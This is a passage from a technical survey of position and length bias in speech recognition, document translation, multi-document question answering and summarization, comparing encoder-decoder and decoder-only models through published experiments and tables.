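More recent measurements do show where some speech went missing. *NPUsper* (2026) compares systems that run Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder recognizer, on live audio. Some runs of one system, Whisper-Streaming, stopped before the recording ended. On TED talks, its average error rate was 91% measured against the full transcript but 11% against the part it had reached, so the lost words were at the end. The model's attention is probably not the cause. On another test set, Whisper-Streaming had an error rate of 31%, while two other systems built on the same Whisper model had 12% and 13%, so the difference must come from the software around the model.

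### When the segment edges disappear

Modern recognizers can also depend on absolute location. *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings*, by Apple researchers Swietojanski, Li and colleagues (2025), studied a model whose encoder lets each frame draw on up to 11.52 seconds of earlier audio and 0.96 seconds of later audio. In training, the encoder processed each segment separately. The first frames of a segment have no earlier audio to draw on, which makes their vectors distinctive, and the decoder had learned to use these edge effects to keep the frames in order.

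When the encoder instead processes a continuous recording and the decoder receives one segment's vectors from the middle of it, the edge effects are gone. The decoder then repeated the same passages and often failed to write the token that ends the output. Its word error rate rose from 5.1% to 295%, which is possible because every repeated word counts as an error. Swietojanski and colleagues tried three changes to training:

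| Changes to training | Separate segments | Continuous audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 295 |
| Joining neighbouring segments | 4.9 | 295 |
| Joining, plus surrounding audio for the encoder | 4.9 | 40.3 |
| Joining, plus position codes | 5.0 | 145 |
| All three | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Joining segments gave the model training examples of up to two and a half minutes, but the error on continuous audio did not change, because long segments have edges too. The model failed because it had lost the edges it used to track its position, not because the segments were too long, since the segments to be transcribed were the same in both columns. Including the surrounding audio removed the edges from training, and the position codes gave the decoder another way to track its position. The codes restart at each segment, so they never go beyond the numbers seen in training. Chorowski and colleagues had taken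 the opposite approach to a similar problem, making the decoder depend less on absolute location.

The errors here are mostly insertions, whereas Chiu's model mostly deleted words. A model that loses its place in the input can therefore produce too much text as well as too little. Swietojanski and colleagues do not break the errors down by position in the segment.

Length also remains a problem for decoder-only speech models. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) describes a model trained on clips of up to 20 seconds and tested on joined audiobook clips. Its word error rate was 0.62% on one minute of speech and 33% to 38% on 20 minutes, depending on the version. The error rate of a simpler recognizer without a language model also rose, but only to 12.4%.

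### Training lengths in document translation

Most translation models are trained on sentences, but users often want whole documents translated. In *Addressing the Length Bias Problem in Document-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained English–German encoder-decoders on passages close to a limit of 512 tokens, then tested them on passages of different lengths. Translation quality was best near 512 tokens, fell for shorter passages, and dropped very steeply for longer ones. The researchers call this length bias. Unlike position bias, it concerns the length of the whole input rather than a sentence's place within it.

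Their first remedy changes the mix of lengths in training. For each pass over the data (an epoch), they draw passage lengths $l$, up to a maximum $L$, with probability

$$p_l=\frac{e^{-l/T}}{\sum_{m=1}^{L}e^{-m/T}},\qquad T=e^{\,\text{epoch}-\gamma}$$

With a maximum length of 8 and $\gamma=5$, the model trains on passages of length 1 about 63% of the time in epoch 5 and almost never on passages of length 8. By epoch 8, the mixture is nearly even, with probabilities ranging from 15% for length 1 to 10% for length 8.

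The second remedy counteracts the thinning of attention on long inputs, which Chi and colleagues measured in Flan-T5. It multiplies every attention score by $\log l/\log\iota$, where $l$ is now the length of the input and $\iota$ the average length in training. Suppose the average is 256 tokens and one relevant token has a score of 6 while all others have 0. The relevant token's weight is 0.61 in an input of 256 tokens but 0.16 in one of 2,048. For the longer input, the factor is 1.375, which raises the score to 8.25 and the weight to 0.65.

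The third remedy, sliding decoding, applies when a document exceeds the limit. As the translation proceeds, the model drops the oldest source sentences and their translations from its view, but keeps those translations in the final output. The scores below are BLEU computed over whole documents:

| System | TED talks | European Parliament | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on documents | 28.48 | 33.58 | 27.33 |
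| With new length mix and scaled attention | 28.95 | 34.32 | 28.52 |
| With sliding decoding as well | 28.43 | 34.33 | 27.95 |

The first two systems translate long documents in pieces of up to 512 tokens, and the third translates them whole. Sliding decoding does no better than cutting the document into pieces, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors build up along the way. It does better than feeding the model an input beyond its limit, where the other systems' quality collapses. On the parliamentary texts, the length mix alone scored 34.37 and scaled attention alone 33.72, so nearly all of the gain came from the training data.

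An earlier study, *Rethinking Document-level Neural Machine Translation* (2020), points the same way. Sun, Wang and colleagues trained an unmodified Transformer on whole documents and on the same documents split into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, so a document of eight sentences yields 15 training examples. On English–German TED talks, with only 1,700 talks to train on, the model scored 29.27, compared with 4.70 after training on whole documents alone. On the parliamentary texts, with 118,000 documents, the scores were 34.48 and 34.16, so the failure on the talks probably had more to do with too few long examples than with a limit of the architecture. Sun and colleagues also found that a model trained only on sentences did badly on long passages, one trained only on documents did badly on short ones, and one trained on the mixture worked at every length.

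### Where in the document the errors fall

A low score for a long document does not show which part the model translated badly. Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2024), in *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, looked into this with English TED talks translated into French. They cut the same talks into inputs of different lengths and always scored the complete talk. Their models were the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 and TowerBase, a decoder-only model with seven billion parameters. These are BLEU scores for the 2014 talks:

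| Input length in tokens | NLLB-200 | TowerBase (decoder-only) |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 45.1 | 43.4 |
| 256 | 33.9 | 44.0 |
| 512 | 14.6 | 42.9 |
| 1,024 | 8.8 | 38.5 |
| 2,048 | not given | 24.0 |

BLEU penalizes translations that are too short. At 512 tokens, NLLB-200's penalty factor was 0.44, which corresponds to an output a little over half as long as the human translation. The share of outputs that looped, repeating a long phrase, also rose from 4% at 256 tokens to 35% at 512. The repetition was usually in the last part of the translation.

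Peng and colleagues then took sentences from the late parts of long talks and compared translations of the same sentence at up to seven positions in the input. They measured quality with COMET, which uses a neural network to predict human ratings. In all but three comparisons, the translation from the earlier position was at least as good, and usually significantly better. The differences were as large as 12.7 points for NLLB-200 and 26.3 for TowerBase. The sentences were the same, so their content can't explain the differences. But a sentence at a later position was also in a longer input, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of position and length.

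Fine-tuning on long passages helped both NLLB-200 and TowerBase a great deal, but longer inputs still scored lower, even at lengths included in training. Because training covers late positions less than early ones, Peng and colleagues shifted the position numbers to make the coverage more even. With a realistic mix of passage lengths, the shift raised NLLB-200's scores by 3.7 to 8.8 points on inputs of 768 tokens or more. It made almost no difference for TowerBase, which uses relative position encoding. Dependence on absolute position therefore explains only part of NLLB-200's lower scores on long inputs.

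In translation, it is also hard to tell whether errors come from how a model uses the input or from how it writes the output. The late part of the source is usually translated late, when the decoder has already written a long text that may contain mistakes. One example in *Non-Autoregressive Document-Level Machine Translation* (2023) suggests that accumulated mistakes are not the only cause of poor translation near the end. The paper's models write all the words at once, so a late word can't inherit an error from an earlier one, yet the translation was good at the beginning and poor at the end. Models that matched each output sentence to its source sentence kept the same quality throughout. This is a single document, but the result is consistent with a decoder failing to track which part of the input to translate.

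Recent decoder-only models show much less of this decline. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) examined about 6,000 segments of English Wikipedia articles that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout had translated into French as whole documents. To allow for harder passages, the study subtracted the average score of systems that translate sentence by sentence. Later segments were still slightly worse, but the rank correlation between position and quality was weaker than 0.05 in every case. DeepSeek-R1's was about –0.03, so the later of two random segments was the worse one about 51.5% of the time. The study covers one language pair and one kind of text.

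Smaller decoder-only models still have trouble with whole documents. *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cuts documents into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens for both training and translation, so that input lengths in translation match those in training. Even without further training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 30.0 on chunks and 25.9 on whole talks when translating from English. The scores were nearly equal when it translated into English, at 35.4 on chunks and 35.5 on whole talks.

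## Question answering when the answer is moved

In Peng and colleagues' translation test, a sentence at a later position was also in a longer input, so the effects of position and length were hard to separate. They are easier to separate in question answering, because a researcher can give a model a question and several documents, only one of which contains the answer, and then change that document's position without changing the length of the input.

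### One right document among distractors

Liu, Lin and colleagues built this test (*Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, 2023) from 2,655 questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. For "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the model receives an instruction to answer from the search results, then a numbered list of documents, then the question. The document titled "List of Nobel laureates in Physics" names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The others, such as "Scientist" and "Norwegian Americans", are distractors, which don't contain the answer.

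The distractors were the passages that a version of Contriever ranked highest for the question, excluding any that contained the answer, so many of them look relevant. Each input contained 10, 20 or 30 documents, none longer than 100 tokens. A model got credit if its output contained an accepted answer.

Position had a large effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the decoder-only models in the test. It answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no documents and 88.3% with only the document containing the answer. With 20 documents, it answered 75.8% correctly when that document came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it came tenth, which is slightly worse than with no documents.

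Liu and colleagues tested two other explanations for the effect of position. The first was that models had learned that search results start with the best one, since the distractors ran from most to least relevant. When the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models so, accuracy fell slightly for answers at the start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the curve stayed U-shaped. The second explanation was that the distractors were too confusing. Replacing them with random Wikipedia passages made all the models more accurate, but accuracy still depended on position.

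### Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5 by position

Liu and colleagues also tested two encoder-decoder models, Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL. Their instruction tuning used inputs of up to 2,048 tokens for Flan-UL2 and 512 for Flan-T5-XXL. Both models can accept longer inputs because they encode the distance between tokens rather than each token's absolute position.

When the input fit within Flan-UL2's training length, the model's accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst answer positions. On longer inputs, its accuracy dropped when the answer was in the middle. Flan-T5-XXL showed a similar trend, with a larger drop on longer inputs.

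In the caption to their chart, they describe the shortest stacks as within the training length of both models. That can't be right for Flan-T5-XXL, which has a training length of 512 tokens. Chi and colleagues, who ran the same test on Flan-T5, give the length of ten documents as about 1,700 tokens, more than three times that limit. The finding that encoder-decoders are robust within their training length is therefore based on one model and one stack size.

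Chi and colleagues published the scores by position for three sizes of Flan-T5, all trained on 512 tokens. The middle position is the fifth of 10 documents, the tenth of 20 and the fifteenth of 30. The last column covers every position they tested.

| Model | Documents | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 10 | 60.6 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 12.6 |
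| Flan-T5-Large | 20 | 54.5 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 16.5 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 30 | 52.6 | 34.0 | 37.9 | 18.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 10 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 8.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 20 | 60.6 | 45.1 | 55.3 | 15.5 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 30 | 58.4 | 39.9 | 54.8 | 18.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 10 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 64.6 | 4.1 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 20 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 62.4 | 10.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 30 | 58.9 | 47.5 | 61.2 | 13.7 |

The gap grows with input length at every model size. But the largest model's score varied by only 4.1 points with ten documents, an input far beyond its training length, so the gap does not widen abruptly once the input exceeds that length.

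The shape of the curve depends on the size of the model. Flan-T5-Large, the smallest, has nearly pure lead bias, with little or no recovery at the end. The two larger models do worst when the answer is in the middle, and Flan-T5-XXL does best with the answer last on the longer stacks. All three share an architecture and a training length, so neither alone can determine whether a model does better with the answer first or last. Among decoder-only models, Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama-2, with seven billion parameters, favored only the end, while the larger versions had U-shaped curves.

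Flan-T5 also followed the human pattern closely when summarizing. Its low bias on news articles and forum posts evidently doesn't carry over to a stack of several thousand tokens.

Chi and colleagues suspected that attention thins out most in the middle of a long input. To counter this, they sharpened the encoder's attention weights by dividing every attention score by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax. A token whose score is 2 points above another's normally gets 7.4 times the other's weight, but with $\tau=0.75$ it gets 14.4 times. Without retraining the model, they lowered $\tau$ in steps until the largest weights on a long input were, on average, about as large as on an input of 512 tokens.

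If thin attention causes the dip in accuracy for answers in the middle, sharpening attention should help most there, and it did. With 30 documents, Flan-T5-XL gained 2.5 points when the answer was in the first document, 6.0 when it was in the tenth and 0.9 when it was in the last. But the gap between its best and worst positions shrank only from 18.5 to 16.0 points. Flan-T5-XXL's gap shrank from 13.7 to 10.2 points, partly because its accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the answer was in the last document. Either thin attention is a minor cause of the dip, or using one temperature for all layers is too crude a correction.

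### The case for the two-way encoder

Liu and colleagues suggest that encoder-decoders use their inputs better because a two-way encoder processes each document in the context of the later ones. This might help the model judge which documents matter most. In a decoder-only model, the vectors for the third document can't include information from the fifteenth, or from a question that comes after all of them. The causal-mask theorem also predicts that a two-way encoder will favor the beginning less.

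The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder, because Flan-UL2 also differs from the decoder-only models in training data, size and position encoding. The decoder-only models also vary widely. With ten documents, the gap between positions was 4.0 points for MPT-30B-Instruct, 4.6 for Claude-1.3 and 15.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. MPT is much closer to Flan-UL2 than to GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though it has a causal mask. Liu and colleagues also don't report a score without documents for Flan-UL2. If it knew many of the answers from its training, the document's position would matter less, which would make its gap smaller.

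*Lost in the Middle* also tested decoder-only models with the question both before and after the documents. This gave them part of the advantage of encoder-decoder models, because every document's vectors could reflect the question. On an artificial task, in which the model had to return the value stored under a random 36-character key, GPT-3.5-Turbo had been right only 45.6% of the time at its worst position with 300 keys. With the question repeated, it made no errors. On the document stacks, the same change barely affected the results, so seeing the question early is not enough to fix the problem in these models. It might be enough if each document's vectors could also reflect the documents after it, but repeating the question doesn't test that.

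Salvatore and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training both kinds of model on the same lists of nouns. The GPT-2 models favored the start of the list, while T5 did not. This supports the hypothesis, but the lists were only 64 words long and had no question or distractors.

A two-way encoder doesn't by itself let a model find an answer in an input much longer than those it has learned to handle. T5Gemma and its successor, T5Gemma 2, both have one, but Zhang and colleagues report that the two sizes of T5Gemma scored 0.2 and 0.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, while the largest T5Gemma 2 scored 81.7. T5Gemma 2's newer starting model and long training inputs probably explain most of the improvement.

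The clearest evidence of the encoder's effect comes from a test that moves the question rather than the answer. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave models multiple-choice reading tests with the passage either before or after the question and its four options. On average, 21 decoder-only models were 14.72 points more accurate with the passage first. For Flan-T5, whose encoder received the whole prompt, the difference was 2.30 points.

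When the question and options came first, the decoder-only models did about as well as they did with no passage at all. The causal mask explains this, because it prevents the options from attending to a passage that comes after them. The model can compare the two only when it writes its answer. Ok and Lee confirmed this explanation with two experiments. Blocking the options from attending to the passage when the passage came first lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%, and repeating the options after the passage when the question and options came first raised it by 8.2 points.

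Encoder-only models such as BERT showed a difference of 0.02 points, but this is weak evidence because they seem to have scored close to chance on these tests. The Flan-T5 result is more informative and shows that an encoder can connect a question with a passage in either order. Each test had only one passage, though, so the result doesn't show that the encoder would find the right passage equally well wherever it appeared in a stack.

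### Ten paragraphs with the question in front

In Liu and colleagues' test, the question came last, so the last document was also the closest to the question. A model could favor it for either reason. Ivgi, Shaham and Berant (2022) put the question at the front in *Efficient Long-Text Understanding with Short-Text Models*, and their results suggest that distance from the question matters more than distance from the start.

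They took questions from SQuAD and combined the paragraph that answers each question with nine random paragraphs from other articles. In the ordered version, the answer paragraph always came first. In the shuffled version, it could be anywhere. They trained and tested each model separately on each version, so a model trained on the ordered version could learn that the answer is always in the first paragraph. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, tested already trained models without further training.

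All the models were built on BART-base, which accepts up to 1,024 tokens. F1 scores measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A BART model that received only the correct paragraph scored 88.1, which serves as the ceiling.

One model, an ordinary BART that read only about the first 1,000 tokens of the joined text, did much worse on the shuffled version. When the answer paragraph fell after the cutoff, the model never received it. This is a simpler explanation than the one Ivgi and colleagues give, which is a lack of contact between the question and the answer paragraph.

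LED, a version of BART with sparse attention, can read the whole text. To save computation, most tokens attend only to neighbors within a window of 256 tokens. But the question's tokens are global, so they attend to every token and every token attends to them. LED did well in both versions with global tokens, but without them it did much worse when the paragraphs were shuffled.

In each encoder layer, information can travel at most 128 tokens in either direction. The encoder has six layers, so nothing from the question can reach a token more than about 768 tokens away. The encoder can use the question to interpret the answer paragraph if that paragraph comes first, but if it comes eighth or ninth, its vectors contain nothing about the question. The decoder still attends to both the question and the answer paragraph, but evidently too late to make up for the loss.

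### How SLED reads a long input

SLED, Ivgi and colleagues' method, keeps the question next to every part of the document. It works with any encoder-decoder model and needs no new pre-training.

1. Cut the document into overlapping chunks of 256 tokens, so that each chunk starts 128 tokens after the previous one.
2. Put the question in front of every chunk.
3. Run the encoder on each chunk separately.
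4. From each chunk, keep the vectors of the middle 128 tokens. The 64 tokens on either side were there only to provide context. The first and last chunks also keep their outer edge.
5. Encode the question once more on its own, put its vectors in front of the ones kept from the chunks, and let the decoder attend to the whole list.

A 1,024-token document gives seven chunks. The first supplies the vectors for tokens 1 to 192, the next five supply 128 vectors each, and the last supplies the remaining 192. The decoder then has one vector for every token, as it would after an ordinary encoder.

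This also saves computation. An ordinary encoder compares every token with every other one, which takes about 268 million comparisons per layer for a document of 16,384 tokens. SLED splits the document into 127 chunks and makes about 65,500 comparisons in each, or 8.3 million in total, if the question is short enough to ignore.

On the ten-paragraph test, SLED scored 87.6, half a point below the model that received only the right paragraph, and it performed about equally well in both versions. The decoder could pick out the relevant chunk even though about nine tenths of the text was irrelevant.

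The method processes late paragraphs the same way as early ones. It puts the question directly before each chunk, whether the chunk comes from the top of the document or from token 15,000. It also restarts the position numbers with each chunk, so late paragraphs avoid the shifted numbers that made BART do worse in Sinha and colleagues' tests.

Another experiment by Ivgi and colleagues separates the effect of the question from the effect of the chunks. They trained a SLED model with the question in its own chunk instead of in front of the others. Its scores fell significantly in both versions, but were practically the same whether or not the answer paragraph came first.

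| Model | Which paragraphs the encoder reads with the question | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| BART, cut at about 1,000 tokens | Those before the cut | Large drop |
| LED without global tokens | Those near the question | Large drop |
| LED with global tokens | All | Small drop |
| SLED with the question in its own chunk | None | Almost none, but low scores throughout |
| SLED | All | Almost none |

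Answers near the start have an advantage only in models where the question reaches some paragraphs but not others. Repeating the question in every chunk gives all paragraphs access to it, which eliminates the advantage. Omitting the question from every chunk also eliminates the advantage, but accuracy is lower.

Ivgi and colleagues also found that removing the question's separate vectors from the decoder's input barely changed the scores, because the encoder had already incorporated the relevant information into the chunks.

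This paper's results don't support the general claim Liu and colleagues cite it for, that encoder-decoder models do significantly better when the relevant information is at the start. Only the BART that lost part of its input and the LED without global tokens did much better with the relevant information at the start. SLED and the standard LED had little or no such advantage. None of the four was an ordinary encoder-decoder that attends to the whole input at once, like the Flan-UL2 model that Liu and colleagues tested.

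### Encoding each passage on its own

SLED adapts an earlier method for answering questions from search results, fusion-in-decoder, which Izacard and Grave introduced. *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes a typical version built on T5. The encoder reads each retrieved passage separately, together with the question, and the decoder attends to the joined results. If $\tilde p_i$ is passage $i$ with the question and the title attached, $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder, the answer is

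$$a=D\bigl([E(\tilde p_1);\,E(\tilde p_2);\,\dots;\,E(\tilde p_n)]\bigr)$$

*Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) notes that passage order doesn't affect a Fusion-in-Decoder model's prediction, so there is no need to shuffle passages in training. This is because the attention formula has no term for position. A passage encoded on its own gets the same keys and values wherever it stands in the list, so swapping two passages reorders the terms of the weighted average without changing their sum. This holds only approximately for SLED, because moving a paragraph within a continuous text changes where the chunks are cut.

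The guarantee holds only if cross-attention ignores position, as it does in T5 and BART but perhaps not in T5Gemma 2. Ignoring order is also a disadvantage when the order is informative. If a search engine puts its best result first, a fusion-in-decoder model can't use that ranking.

These methods weaken Liu and colleagues' suggestion that context between documents might help a model treat all positions equally. Fusion-in-decoder encodes each document separately, yet position has no effect. So a model doesn't need to read the documents together to treat all positions equally. The decoder can compare them, because its softmax covers the tokens of all the documents. Context between documents could still help an ordinary encoder like Flan-UL2's. The evidence from SLED also comes from an easier test than Liu and colleagues', with random distractors and models trained for the task.

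Some questions need facts from two places. Ivgi and colleagues tested SLED on such questions with HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two paragraphs, and used chunks of 128 tokens so that the paragraphs fell into different chunks. SLED scored 76.5, against 78.6 for a BART that read both paragraphs together. It clearly beat a BART that received only the paragraph containing the answer, so the decoder must have combined information from separate chunks. Single-token chunks, which leave all the combining to the decoder, gave poor results.

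The method is weaker when a passage can't be understood without distant text. Ivgi and colleagues give the example of a chapter that contains "they were walking into the room" when the names of the people and the room appear several chapters earlier. The encoder can't resolve "they", so the decoder has to.

SLED improved scores on most of the question-answering tests in SCROLLS, a benchmark of long documents, compared with cutting the text at 1,024 tokens. With a large BART, it raised the score on questions about research papers from 29.2 to 46.9, and on questions about books and film scripts from 18.3 to 24.1. It made no difference to the overall score on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long articles and stories. In most cases the models had been losing answers because the text containing them had been cut, which has nothing to do with attention.

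### Decoder-only models in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested decoder-only models from 2023, and the gaps are now much smaller. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer decoder-only models in four languages. They used 500 questions per language and 20 documents per question, and placed the document containing the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for models answering without extended reasoning.

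| Language | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Chinese | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Arabic | 6.7 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 9.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Average | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English corresponds to about ten questions out of 500. Like the sensitivity index for retrievers, this measure is above zero by chance even for an unbiased model, so a gap this small is weak evidence of bias. Qwen3-1.7B's gap is about three times as large in English and well above GPT-5.2's in every language. Li and colleagues found that most models still did best with the right document at the start or the end, so the U shape is flatter but still present.

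GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in the 2023 test with 20 documents was 22 points, but this isn't directly comparable to Li and colleagues' result. They chose their distractors at random from the same dataset, which makes the right document easier to spot than among Contriever's top results. Position still mattered with random distractors in 2023, so the easier test can't explain all of the improvement. Without a run on the harder distractors, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models.

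For the same reason, these figures don't show that current decoder-only models have overtaken the encoder-decoders. GPT-5.2's 2.1 points and Flan-UL2's 1.9 are similar, but Flan-UL2 was tested with half as many documents, harder distractors, and inputs close to the maximum length it was trained on.

### Reasoning before answering

Li and colleagues also ran two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, in a mode that writes a long chain of reasoning before the answer. In this mode, accuracy varied less with the position of the document containing the answer. This is probably because the reasoning comes after the whole input, so every new token can attend to all the documents and the question. The model can restate the relevant passage in its reasoning and answer from that copy, wherever the original was.

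To see what reasoning contributed, Li and colleagues examined the 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 cases, and in 18 it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The other 22 had no clear explanation. Most of the explained errors were errors in comparing documents, not failures to reach a certain part of the input. The sample includes questions that the model got wrong at every position without reasoning, so it is better evidence of why reasoning improves accuracy in general than of why it makes accuracy more even across positions.

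Even a short prompt to reason can reduce position bias, though not in every case. In a multiple-choice test with no documents, Li and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step cut the gap between its best and worst positions from 15.3 to 5.1 points. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points with or without that request. When the prompt also included worked examples, GPT-5.2's gap was larger with reasoning (8.1 points) than without it (2.2 points).

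Ok and Lee found a similar effect on the order of passage and question. When their 21 decoder-only models reasoned before answering, the advantage of putting the passage first fell from 14.72 to 7.47 points. But accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 58.1% with the passage first and from 54.5% to 50.6% with it last, so this isn't a clear gain. The scores with and without reasoning also come from different scoring methods, and Ok and Lee list a limit of 16 output tokens for all their experiments, which would leave almost no room to reason. Their result for Google's Gemini 3 Flash is more convincing. Without reasoning, it scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last, and reasoning reduced the difference from 11.84 to 1.97 points.

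None of these experiments tried reasoning with an encoder-decoder. Without reasoning, Flan-T5 came close to Gemini's 1.97 points, at 2.30, because its encoder can connect the question and the passage before the decoder generates its first word. The decoder-only models had to generate extra text to get the same benefit, and Li and colleagues note that the added time and computation may make this impractical for applications that need an immediate answer.

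## Long reports and sets of documents: what summaries leave out

Readers are less likely to notice an omission from a summary than a wrong or missing answer to a question, because most of them haven't read the source. Documents in a set also often reach the model in an arbitrary order. If that order changes the summary, two readers with the same documents can reach different conclusions.

### Trial reports in 100 different orders

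DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, measured this effect on two tasks in which order should not matter. In one, a model reads about 27 short reviews of a film and writes a brief verdict like those on Rotten Tomatoes. In the other, it reads reports of about seven clinical trials and writes the conclusion of a medical review. They fine-tuned encoder-decoder models (Pegasus, PRIMERA, LED and several sizes of T5 and Flan-T5) for both tasks and also tested GPT-4, a decoder-only model.

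They shuffled each set of documents 100 times and had the model summarize every version. GPT-4 got only ten orders per set, to save money. A separate model estimated how positive each film verdict was, and a program called RobotReviewer judged whether each medical summary reported a significant treatment effect. For the medical reviews, they measured disagreement between orders by entropy:

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

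Here $p$ is the share of a review's 100 summaries that report an effect. The entropy is 0 when all the summaries agree and 1 when they split evenly. If 70 report an effect and 30 do not, the entropy is 0.88.

The sentiment of the encoder-decoders' film summaries varied widely with the order of the inputs. For some medical reviews, the same model reported an effect in some orders and no effect in others. GPT-4 varied less, but its output still changed with order. DeYoung and colleagues show the amount of variation only in charts. RobotReviewer's readings of the summaries are also noisy, matching the trials' pooled statistical result for only 68.6% of the summaries written by human experts. Some of the apparent reversals may therefore be RobotReviewer's errors.

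Giorgi, Soldaini and colleagues (2022) report results in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* that seem to contradict these. They reordered the inputs of encoder-decoder summarizers on five datasets and found no significant change in ROUGE or in BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. The exception was WCEP-10, a news collection whose documents are partly sorted by relevance. Shuffling them lowered the scores, possibly because the models had learned that the most relevant documents come first.

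The two studies probably differ because they measured different things, not because they used different data, since one of the five datasets also consists of Cochrane medical reviews, the kind DeYoung and colleagues used. Shuffling can change one review's conclusion from "effective" to "no effect" and another's from "no effect" to "effective", leaving the average score unchanged. Giorgi and colleagues also found that you can't tell much about omissions from average scores. When they deleted documents, starting with those least similar to the human summary, the scores hardly moved until more than 60% of the documents were gone. This means that either the models or the human summaries used only a few of the documents.

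DeYoung and colleagues also took films with mixed reviews and deleted between 10% and 100% of the positive ones, then did the same with the negative ones. The models' verdicts changed too little, and often only after a large change in the mix. The researchers suggest that the models may have memorized published verdicts in pre-training. In that case, a verdict could be right for the film without coming from the reviews in the input.

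### Tweets from three groups

When the documents come from different groups of people, their order can determine whose views the summary reflects. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, used 25 topics, each with 90 tweets split equally among African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. The models wrote five-sentence summaries of the tweets in shuffled order and in three grouped orders, each with a different group first.

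To measure fairness, they compared each summary $S$ with the tweets $D_g$ of each group by cosine similarity and took the difference between the best- and worst-represented groups:

$$\Delta=\max_g\,\mathrm{sim}(S,D_g)-\min_g\,\mathrm{sim}(S,D_g)$$

A gap of zero means that the summary is equally similar to all three groups.

| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
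|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| LED | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Pegasus | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 (decoder-only) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus (decoder-only) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All five encoder-decoders produced summaries that were most similar to whichever group of tweets came first. BART's summaries had a similarity of 0.64 to the White-aligned tweets when these came first, 0.44 when they came second and 0.41 when they came last. The human summaries showed no position bias. Scores for text quality hardly changed with the order, and average ROUGE-L stayed between 0.14 and 0.15, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

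Shuffling nearly closed the gap for most of the encoder-decoders, and Olabisi and Agrawal recommend it. They also found that word overlap between summary and tweets was about even across positions after shuffling, and concluded that the models favor early tweets only when those tweets are similar in language. The even overlap may have a simpler explanation. A summary that copies a few early tweets also shares words with other tweets in the same dialect. Those other tweets are next to the copied ones when the input is grouped by dialect, but shuffling scatters them, which evens out the overlap across positions. Shuffling may therefore balance the groups without making the model use more of the tweets.

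Shuffling did not reduce Claude's gap, which was about 0.05 in every order. The White-aligned tweets were always the best represented and the African-American ones the worst, so position was not the cause. A small gap also doesn't make a summary useful. BART had the smallest gap on shuffled input, but Olabisi and Agrawal's example of its output is mostly a string of copied tweets.

### Decoder-only models and the middle of the input

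Decoder-only models can also write fluent summaries that miss part of the input. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* put one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones, labelled it as relevant and told the models to summarize only that one. Scores still fell when the relevant document was in the middle. Among the decoder-only models, Mistral and Xgen scored highest when it came first, and Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 when it came first or last. Flan-UL2, the only encoder-decoder in the study, scored highest when it came last.

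When the document was in the middle of the input, GPT-3.5's summaries were rated less informative and less well supported by the source. Their ratings for coherence and general quality stayed high wherever the document was, which helps to explain why readers don't notice the problem.

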